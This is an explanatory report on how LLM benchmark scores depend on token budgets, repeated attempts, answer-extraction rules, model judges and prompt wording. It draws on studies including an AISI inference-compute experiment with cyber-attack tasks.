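Averaging many runs gives a better estimate of how often one try succeeds. It doesn't tell anyone how often the model would succeed *at least once* in several tries, which can be a much larger number. If each try succeeds 30% of the time and the tries are independent, all five fail with probability 0.7^5 = 17%. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

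A benchmark score of 30% doesn't justify this calculation, however. The model may have a 30% chance on every question, or it may always solve three questions in ten and never solve the other seven. In the second case, five tries still give a score of 30%.

Real results fall between these extremes. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried 107 planning and scheduling problems three times each. It solved 47 (44%) at least once and 14 (13%) every time. If every problem had been equally hard for it, solving 44% at least once would imply a 17.5% chance of success per try, and the expected number of problems solved all three times would be less than one. So some problems were easy for the agent and others nearly impossible, and each further try would have added fewer newly solved problems.

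Some models get the same low score every time they attempt a task. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests office work in ordinary business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs. Qwen's best run on the same task scored 0.80, matching Claude Opus's best, but Qwen didn't reach that score in its other runs.

Getting five answers doesn't help much if the user can't tell which is right. If the answer is a computer program with a good set of tests, the user can run all five and keep one that works, so the user's chance of getting a right answer is the full 83%. For a question about history or medicine, the user may have to take the most common answer. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one popular mistake comes up 40% of the time, a vote will usually pick the mistake, and adding more votes makes this more likely. After five tries, the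 model has an 83% chance of producing the right answer at least once, but the user's chance of ending up with it may be below 30%.

### Up to 100 million tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured what models can do with far more tokens and many submissions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) sets a *total token budget* for a whole attempt at a task, which may span many calls. The budget counts everything the model reads and writes, so a long attempt uses much of it on rereading earlier steps.

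The main experiment compared six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its working passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. On three of the five benchmarks, it could also run code. In half of the attempts, every submission received only the reply "Your answer has been saved". In the other half, the model learned whether its answer was right, or how many points it had earned. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition, and the best submission in each attempt counted.

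McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two computer-security tests. The first, which covered ten models, is a set of *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The second, The Last Ones, covered five models and simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published limit (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
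|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
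| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

The two large gains varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 10.4 and 11.0 points, nearly as big as the gains themselves. The small gains also need careful reading, because the two software benchmarks already had generous limits and McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the usual range. For TerminalBench, that range starts below a million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same work, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Whether tests of software work leave much out therefore depends on which published limit the gain is measured from.

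On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving before reaching the usual limit of only 16,000 tokens. Extra tokens help more when a model can try something, check it and correct it than when the answer depends on medical facts it either knows or doesn't. That could explain the plateau, but McFadyen and colleagues note that the marking or their own set-up could too.

The computer-security tasks had no such early limit. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

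### More tokens or more submissions?

The gains in the table leave out the large effect of allowing resubmission, because the model may resubmit under both the small and the large budget. Published tests usually accept a single answer. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed more than one submission, the share of solved tasks rose by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro improved this much even though it gained almost nothing from a larger budget.

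Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. The model couldn't have gained these points by simply guessing from a list of options, because McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions. But a person who asks a hard question usually has no answer key, so few users could get the larger gain. Feedback mattered less on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Developers can often get such feedback by running their tests.

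Even the gains without feedback depend on someone picking the best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last submission, most scores fell, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept the right answer once they had it. In a small pilot, another language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

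A tester can divide the budget for one long attempt among ten shorter, separate ones and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. This raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. Average scores on the other three benchmarks rose by only 2.8 to 6.3 points, because a tenth of the budget is often too little to finish a long software task.

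The HealthBench figure is probably too high because it uses the best of several marks, and the best mark is more likely to be one that the marker, GPT-4o-mini, set too high. The differences between GPT-4o-mini's marks and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of about 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go up as often as down, but that reasoning applies to an average, not to the best of several marks. The same problem affects the 14-point gain from resubmitting. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, because the marker wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

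### Do newer models gain more?

AISI concludes that newer models benefit from larger budgets more than older ones do, which would mean that tests with a fixed limit increasingly understate progress. The evidence is strong for computer security and weaker in other areas.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models gain more from extra tokens by measuring how much each model's score rose per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun solving tasks. They compared these gains with release dates using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every newer model gained more than every older one and about 0 if age made no difference. For the ten models in the capture-the-flag tasks, τ was 0.94. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, τ was 0.60, but with only six models, a correlation that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in seven. On the remaining three benchmarks, τ was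 between −0.07 and 0.20. Newer models reached higher scores on nearly every benchmark, but they could do so without gaining more from each extra token.

By contrast, newer models gained less from separate attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of them (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A newer model is more likely to solve a task the first time, so it has less to gain from starting again.

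In computer security, the token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates each model's *80% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across models released in the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, though, because AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours.

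These results don't directly show how much a single call leaves out. McFadyen and colleagues gave every call the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. They chose it because earlier work had found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaked there, but a model might not have needed some of the later calls if it had been given 60,000 tokens to reason without interruption. The typical 64,000-token limit for that test also covers only output, while their budget includes input, so the 11.9 points aren't exactly the gain over a published score.

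The samples are also small. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, all from its public set, which newer models may have seen in training. Each task is worth 8 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is between one and two tasks per model.

### When the ability would be dangerous

A test that understates a model's ability may lead a company to choose a worse product for customer service. It may also lead a government to treat a model as safe when the model can break into computer networks.

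If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 20 attempts would cost around $200. An attacker can also easily tell when an attempt has succeeded. Real attackers may get fewer attempts, since failures can alert the defenders, and on some targets every attempt may fail for the same reason.

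A larger token budget can raise the 5% itself. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A rule restricting models that score above, say, 20% would apply to this model only if it were tested at the larger budget. The pattern may not hold outside computer security, and AISI cites results from METR suggesting that it fails for some software tasks.

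Failing every attempt is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A model with a 45% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. After 30 failures in a row, a success rate above 10% becomes unlikely, but only for attempts made in the same way, with the same tools and the same limit. A model can't attempt a task like The Last Ones in a single call without tools, because it has to act, see what happens and decide on the next step. A low score under those conditions would mostly reflect the form of the test.

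A test can't understate a model's ability by much when the score is already high. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of short computer-security problems, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

To argue that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, a tester has to raise the token budget until the score stops rising, and then find out why it stopped. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, a program ended an attempt when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Without feedback, this ended 94% of attempts on FrontierMath and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam before the tokens ran out. Those models had stopped producing new answers under that set-up. A person who pointed out the mistake, or a better tool for checking the work, might have helped them continue.

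## How does the scorer's way of reading answers change the result?

More tokens and more attempts raise a score only if the scorer can read the answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which correctly answered a question about running speed and ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A rule that takes the letter after "answer is" extracts B and gives the mark, but a rule that reads only boxed answers finds nothing and scores the response zero.

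Testers mainly use five methods to read and mark answers, often in combination:

| Method | How it works | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | Looks for a set form, such as a box or "Answer: B" | Misses a right answer in another form |
| Last number | Takes the last number in the text | Takes a number from a closing remark |
| Equivalence check | Tests whether the extracted answer equals the key, so that 1/2 matches 0.5 | Can't interpret unusual notation |
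| Option probability | Compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token | Looks at the wrong token |
| Model judge | Asks a second model whether the response agrees with the key | Accepts an unfinished response |

NVIDIA's *Scoring*, part of the guide to an evaluation tool, lists several of these as ready-made components. But each benchmark defines its own scorer, so two tests with the same name can mark the same text differently.

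### Three rules, one set of responses

Verma measured the effect by having Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K questions once, with greedy decoding and a cap of 512 tokens, and then scoring the saved text with three rules:

| Rule | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is", or in a concluding equation | 720 | 54.59% |

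The marker rule lowered scores because some responses continued after the marker or gave the final value later. The phrase rule was meant to be more lenient, but its patterns also matched earlier steps in the working, so it often extracted an intermediate result. It used the last number only when no pattern matched.

The last number in a wrong solution can match the answer key by luck, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. Verma didn't compare the scoring rules with hand grading. Verma's test of token limits gave 92.04% for the same model at the same cap, so something besides the rule also affects these scores.

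The last-number rule did much worse in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025). With a widely used test program's version of this rule, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% on GSM8K, while R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek reasoning model a quarter of its size, scored 85.1%. With a rule that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is", the larger model scored 89.6% and the smaller one 83.4%. Symbols around the numbers may have caused Qwen3-32B's low score, since Jo and colleagues had to adapt the phrase rule to handle dollar signs, commas and full stops.

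They also compare five rules for extracting the answer from one multiple-choice response by Qwen3-32B. One rule found no answer, and another took an answer from the working instead of the conclusion. A third returned the text of the option, but the answer key used a letter. A fourth, which takes the last single capital letter, returned C, the unit of measurement in the answer. Only the fifth returned the correct answer.

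The last-number rule, which takes the last number in a response as the answer, nearly always returns something. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that reuse the same layers several times, it found an answer in all 1,119 GSM8K responses, while a rule that required the phrase "The answer is" found none in 266 of them. But the last-number rule could also replace a correct reading with an unrelated number. One memory-saving method's advantage over another in the study depended on the choice of rule.

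### Looking for the letter in the wrong place

Comparing option probabilities avoids having to search through text, but the scorer has to look at the right token. When Verma compared Qwen3-14B's written MMLU answers with and without examples, two further tests used probabilities on the same 1,000 questions:

| Prompt and scoring method | Score |
|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples, written answer | 77.20% |
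| Plain text, five examples, option probabilities | 75.80% |
| Chat format, five examples, written answer | 75.20% |
| Chat format, letter probabilities at the first token | 21.10% |

A scorer can take the most likely letter for the next token as the model's answer. This suits a plain-text prompt that ends with "Answer:", because the next token should be a letter. In a chat format, the model may start with an ordinary word or with its working. The letters then have very little probability, and the most likely of them may not be the answer the model would have given. One model scored this way did worse than guessing, but it got about three quarters of the questions right when the scorer read its answers properly.

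The gap between scores from written answers and scores from letter probabilities varies too much between models to correct by adding a fixed number of points. In a chat format, it was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma suggests that prompt formats, the way each model splits letters into tokens, or later training could explain the differences, but did not test any of these explanations.

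Even when the scoring method reads the answer from the right place, it can understate a reasoning model's ability if the model has to give the answer letter immediately. In tests by Jo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 72.2% on MMLU when they took its answer from the option probabilities without letting it reason, and 82.1% when they let it reason first and used the extraction rule that worked best for it.

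Their remedy combines the two methods. After the model has reasoned, a second call shows it the question and its own response, followed by "Answer:", and the scorer compares the probabilities of the options at that point. This raised the MMLU scores of the five models by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each. However, the model may sometimes use the second call to solve the question, not just to report the answer already reached. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it handled the second call itself and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B handled it.

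### An improvement that depends on the extractor

Extraction can also make training look more effective than it was. Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Both answered the same 500 ARC-Challenge questions, and four extractors then read the same responses:

| What the extractor reads | Change in score after training |
|---|---|
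| Only the last box | +30.6 points |
| A box or a clearly stated answer | +9.8 points |
| A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| Only a line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 points |

The trained model had learned to put its answers in a box, while the original usually stated them in a sentence. The rule that reads only boxes therefore scored this change in format as an improvement in science. Lyu's extractor measured a gain of 9.8 points, but Lyu acknowledges that this is also too high, because the extractor missed some answers that the original model had written out as a full option.

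Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the gain measured with extractors from public code disappeared under Lyu's extractor. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, 77% disappeared. But on a 32B pair trained by another method, only 2.1% disappeared, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu used new prompts and often paired extractors with benchmarks they weren't written for, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published gains.

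### When is one answer equal to another?

Errors in comparing answers with the key can also make a whole leaderboard unreliable. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard using a new equivalence checker, Math-Verify.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such checkers, including Math-Verify, on answers from a 32B reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder set of problems. Math-Verify also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers, so a checker like this can make a strong model's lead look smaller than it is.

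Checkers can reject correct answers because of how they are formatted. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the four didn't receive exactly the same set. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify's default setting, which could reject a correct answer because of an added full stop. These percentages don't measure how many points a model would lose, because models don't write all of these variants equally often.

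One checker accepted some wrong answers when the numbers were large. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. It also returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers. Some software counts a missing verdict as a wrong answer, so the model loses a mark because the checker failed.

### How accurate is a model judge?

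A second model used as a scorer can recognise a right answer in almost any form, and it does very well with simple answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, GPT-5 agreed with a rule-based scorer on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to questions with integer answers. The rules could find an answer in only 74.1% of the responses to those questions, and the comparison leaves out the rest, which are the most likely to cause problems. When the two scorers disagreed, GPT-5 was more lenient 351 times and stricter 132 times.

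Scorers disagree far more often when answers are complicated. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with an equivalence checker on the same 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 that the checker rejected, and the reverse happened only once. Of the 127, 125 came from problems whose answers take many forms, and two came from AIME, where every answer is an integer.

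To find out which was right, one of the researchers examined 40 of the 127 cases without seeing either verdict, and could decide 34:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer was right, but the checker couldn't match it | 18 |
| The answer key was faulty | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 was wrong to accept the response | 10 |

In eight of its ten mistakes as judge, GPT-5.5 gave credit for partial work in a response that had stopped mid-reasoning. A judge can therefore hide the effect of a tight output cap by passing responses that never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that the checker's failures and faulty answer keys affected 8.7% of all responses, and that the judge's leniency affected 4.0%. Both figures rest on a small sample of disagreements between the judge and the checker, and nobody looked for cases where both made the same mistake.

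Because of such leniency, a judge's extra acceptances need checking. In *StudyBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problems, rule-based scoring accepted 11% of Qwen3-8B's answers. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then accepted 29.31% of the rejected answers, which raised the total to 37%. *StudyBench* counts all of these extra acceptances as right answers that the rules missed. If the judge was as lenient as GPT-5.5, many of them may be wrong.

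In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies and found the same general pattern: when rules make errors, they mostly reject right answers, while model judges mostly accept wrong ones. Exceptions include a 7B judge that rejected 39.2% of correct responses. Some older judges accepted responses that consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

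Software can also misread the judge's verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the scoring program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it gave a 1.5B model 100% on a trivia test. The researchers caught the error because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers.

In Jo and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, another trivia test, Qwen3-32B's answers scored 49.5% when Qwen3-14B was the judge, 93.9% with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 3.1% with Qwen3-32B itself. The 3.1% may come from the way the software read the verdicts, since the smaller Qwen3-14B gave a much more sensible result. Whatever the cause, human checks confirmed that the recorded verdicts of Qwen3-32B were far too harsh and those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B too generous.

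### Wrong answer, wrong form or no answer?

A model can score zero on a question because it gives a wrong answer, a right answer in a form the scorer doesn't accept, or no answer. A wrong answer should always count against the model, but whether the other two should depends on what the test is for.

A wrong answer format should lower a model's score if the prompt states the format clearly and the user needs it, for instance because another program will read the answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts answers the scorer can't extract as wrong because following instructions is part of using a language well. But the scorer couldn't extract an answer from 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones, so the Korean score shows almost nothing about whether the model knew the answers. The researchers later improved the Korean extraction rules and scored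 every response again.

A model shouldn't lose marks for leaving out a format the prompt didn't request, or because the required format doesn't suit the question. In Lyu's tests, the extractor that looked for an "Answer:" line gave many trained models exactly 0%, although the prompts hadn't asked for one. Wang and colleagues describe a problem that asked for an order, but whose answer key contained a mathematical expression. Two models made eight attempts each, and all 16 attempts gave the right order in words, but only two put it in the required box. On a two-part question, Qwen3-8B boxed both correct answers in all eight attempts but got no marks, because the checker read only the last box.

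A missing answer should count as a failure if the score is meant to show what a user would receive. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead leaves out every response without a readable answer, including refusals and empty responses. This hardly affects its scores, because GPT-4o-mini and a set of pattern rules together extracted answers from 99.9% of the responses. If many more responses were unreadable, leaving them out would inflate scores, just as leaving out unfinished responses does.

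## Does rewording the question still change the scores of reasoning models?

Rewording a prompt can change a score either by changing the model's answer or by changing only the form of the answer, so that the scorer misreads it.

Two studies from 2023 made prompt wording a serious concern. Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of few-shot prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and separators, and an older model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions and found that this changed the models' ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, cite both results as background to their study of how wording affects comparisons between models.

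The results of those early tests may not apply to a reasoning model tested zero-shot. The prompt has no worked examples whose format could mislead the model, and the model reasons at length in writing before it answers.

### How can equivalent wordings produce different answers?

A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and computes the probability of the next token from it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the hidden states h₀ and h₁ of two equivalent prompts. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the model then gives to the same next token, they show that, approximately,

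|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

The gradient measures how sharply the log probability changes with the hidden state. If a model gave equivalent prompts nearly the same hidden state, the right-hand side would be close to zero, so the two probabilities would be almost equal. But in Llama 3.2 3B, on multiple-choice science questions, the distance between these hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

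The difference can be small even when its upper limit is high, and the approximation is reliable only when the distance is small. Liu and Chu have better evidence from an experiment. When they forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. But they studied only the next token, in models with at most 4 billion parameters. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, so two wordings could lead to quite different reasoning but the same answer.

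### How much of the effect comes from the scorer?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring. They used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates that differed in instruction wording, option labels and the way they asked for an answer. They tested seven models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with greedy decoding. None of the seven was a reasoning model.

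On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the scorer compared option probabilities. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Hua and colleagues also measured how well the ranking of the models under one template matched the ranking under another. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was always the same, and 0 means that one ranking says nothing about the other:

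| Benchmark | Models compared | Option probabilities or extraction rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the first three benchmarks, the older method also never let the model write an answer, so some of the improvement between the two columns may come from the writing rather than the judge. The MATH result supports the broader claim about scoring, since a careful equivalence checker gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

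But some rankings were still unstable with the judge. With a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, many models can still change order. Models with similar scores can also swap places on ARC-Challenge, where Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.6% and Ministral-8B 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point across the templates.

Human markers found that individual answers varied more than the averages suggest. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark every time. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% did, so for almost half the questions Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness" is therefore too strong for GPQA. The average can stay stable while many answers change if about as many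 go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### Typos, stray quotation marks and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models with 15 kinds of change to the prompt. Some damaged the text, some put stray characters around it, and others added a sentence or paraphrased the question. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, over six multiple-choice benchmarks with zero-shot prompts:

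| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −7.5 |
| Common short words removed | −4.6 | −8.3 | −5.1 |
| Runs of extra spaces in the text | −6.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Quotation marks before and after | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Paraphrase with synonyms | −0.1 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| Paraphrase with new sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 | −0.5 |
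| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Added persona | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Added emotional phrase | −0.6 | −4.1 | −0.8 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the scores of Claude or Qwen3-32B, but damaged text lowered them by several points. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, far more than most people make. Romanou and colleagues used a model judge to check whether four kinds of damage had removed information needed for the answer, and it flagged only five of 2,400 altered questions. A question that keeps this information can still become harder to read.

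GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 3.5 and 5.7 points under nearly every change that added or altered words, and 3.7 points from added spaces around punctuation marks. The losses are similar although the changes are very different, which suggests a common cause. GPT-5 could have memorised some questions in their original wording, which would explain the loss from paraphrasing but not the loss from adding a persona. An unnoticed difference between the original run and the others could explain both. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The average covers only six benchmarks, so the 95% interval for the most harmful paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

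Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They write in the main text that they asked both commercial models for only the answer letter, but an appendix describes a prompt that lets the model reason first and put its answer in a tag. They don't state whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on.

The scoring method probably matters here too, because the paper contains two sets of results for the open models. With the original wording, Qwen3-32B scores 54.8% in one set and 81.5% in the other. The lower score probably comes from option probabilities and the higher one from written answers, since the paper describes both methods. The 27-point gap is much larger than the effect of any paraphrase.

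### Does reasoning protect a model from bad wording?

Romanou and colleagues tested this directly on Claude Opus 4.5. They compared answers with and without *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks the model to write out its steps, under typos, missing words and extra spaces:

| | Original text | Damaged text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written steps | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With written steps | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

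Writing out the steps raised the score and reduced the loss from damaged text by 0.41 points. That reduction is statistically significant because the sample is very large, but it is too small to matter for most purposes. A second model, GPT-5, graded the written steps and rated them slightly lower when the question contained damaged text. Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning protects a model only if the damage doesn't also make the reasoning worse. Lower-rated steps were associated with wrong answers, but harder questions could cause both.

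In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points, almost twice as much as in this smaller test. The smaller test left out questions for which the extractor found no answer. It also appears to have pooled all the questions, whereas the main results give each benchmark equal weight. If leaving out those questions explains much of the gap, then part of Claude's apparent sensitivity came from responses in which the extractor found no answer.

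Some tests that require longer answers showed much larger losses, but these are hard to interpret. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, damaged words lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied the broken words into its code, so a variable called "number" became "numbe r" and the program wouldn't run. On GSM8K, stray characters around the question lowered its score from 65.1% to 20.5%. But Jo and colleagues used a suitable extraction rule and got a far higher score from the same model on GSM8K. So the extractor was probably missing correct answers even before the stray characters were added, and they may have made this worse.

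### Do changed rankings mean much?

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between two models that were almost tied. Some types of change affected the rankings much more than others. Rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.91 when Romanou and colleagues added spaces around punctuation, 0.84 to 0.89 when they paraphrased the questions, and only 0.63 when they added blank lines at the beginning and end.

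They also estimate that changes to the prompt explain about half the variance in most open models' results, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. The calculation works like the earlier split between luck in the questions and luck in the run, with different prompts replacing repeated runs. But they ran each prompt only once, so any variation in a model's answers to an unchanged prompt is also counted as an effect of the prompt changes. They acknowledge that this makes their estimate an upper limit. The estimate also depends on which changes they chose, since damaging the prompts more heavily would increase it.

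### When a synonym changes the question

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a much larger effect from synonyms. They tested 23 models zero-shot at a temperature of zero. They used a Llama model to replace words with synonyms in one version of each benchmark and to restructure sentences in another, for example by making active sentences passive.

| Benchmark | How they scored it | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from rearranged sentences |
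|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Exact match with the right option | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | Words shared with the key | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (medical cases) | Model judge, out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Rewording lowered the scores of newer models as much as those of older ones. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 9.3 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 9.7. Both models can reason, but Kostić and colleagues don't say whether the models reasoned before answering, or at what effort setting.

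Some synonyms also changed what the question tested. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of theories, so a psychology student might hesitate over the new versions too.

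Kostić and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on surface patterns of words. That may explain some of the drop, but some must come from rewording that removed technical terms from the questions. Brittlebench supports this second explanation. Its synonym substitutions lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B by at most half a point, and human raters had judged nearly all the paraphrases they checked to be good.

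Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. Much of this may be a floor effect. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing gives, so its score could hardly fall when the wording got worse.

Although MMLU scores fell by almost eight points, the order of the models stayed nearly the same. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with rearranged sentences. Rankings on the other two benchmarks were less stable, with values from 0.87 to 0.93. Rewording a prompt can therefore change scores a lot with little effect on how the models rank.

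### Measuring the effect on a comparison

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure the stability of a comparison with the *wording spread* of a pair of models. They take the difference between the two scores under each wording, then subtract the smallest difference from the largest:

wording spread = largest (score A − score B) − smallest (score A − score B)

Kostić and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.1% on MMLU with the original wording and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9%, a lead of 1.2 points. The lead was 0.9 points with rearranged sentences and 0.3 with synonyms. It therefore varied by 0.9 points across the three wordings, although synonyms lowered each model's score by about nine points.

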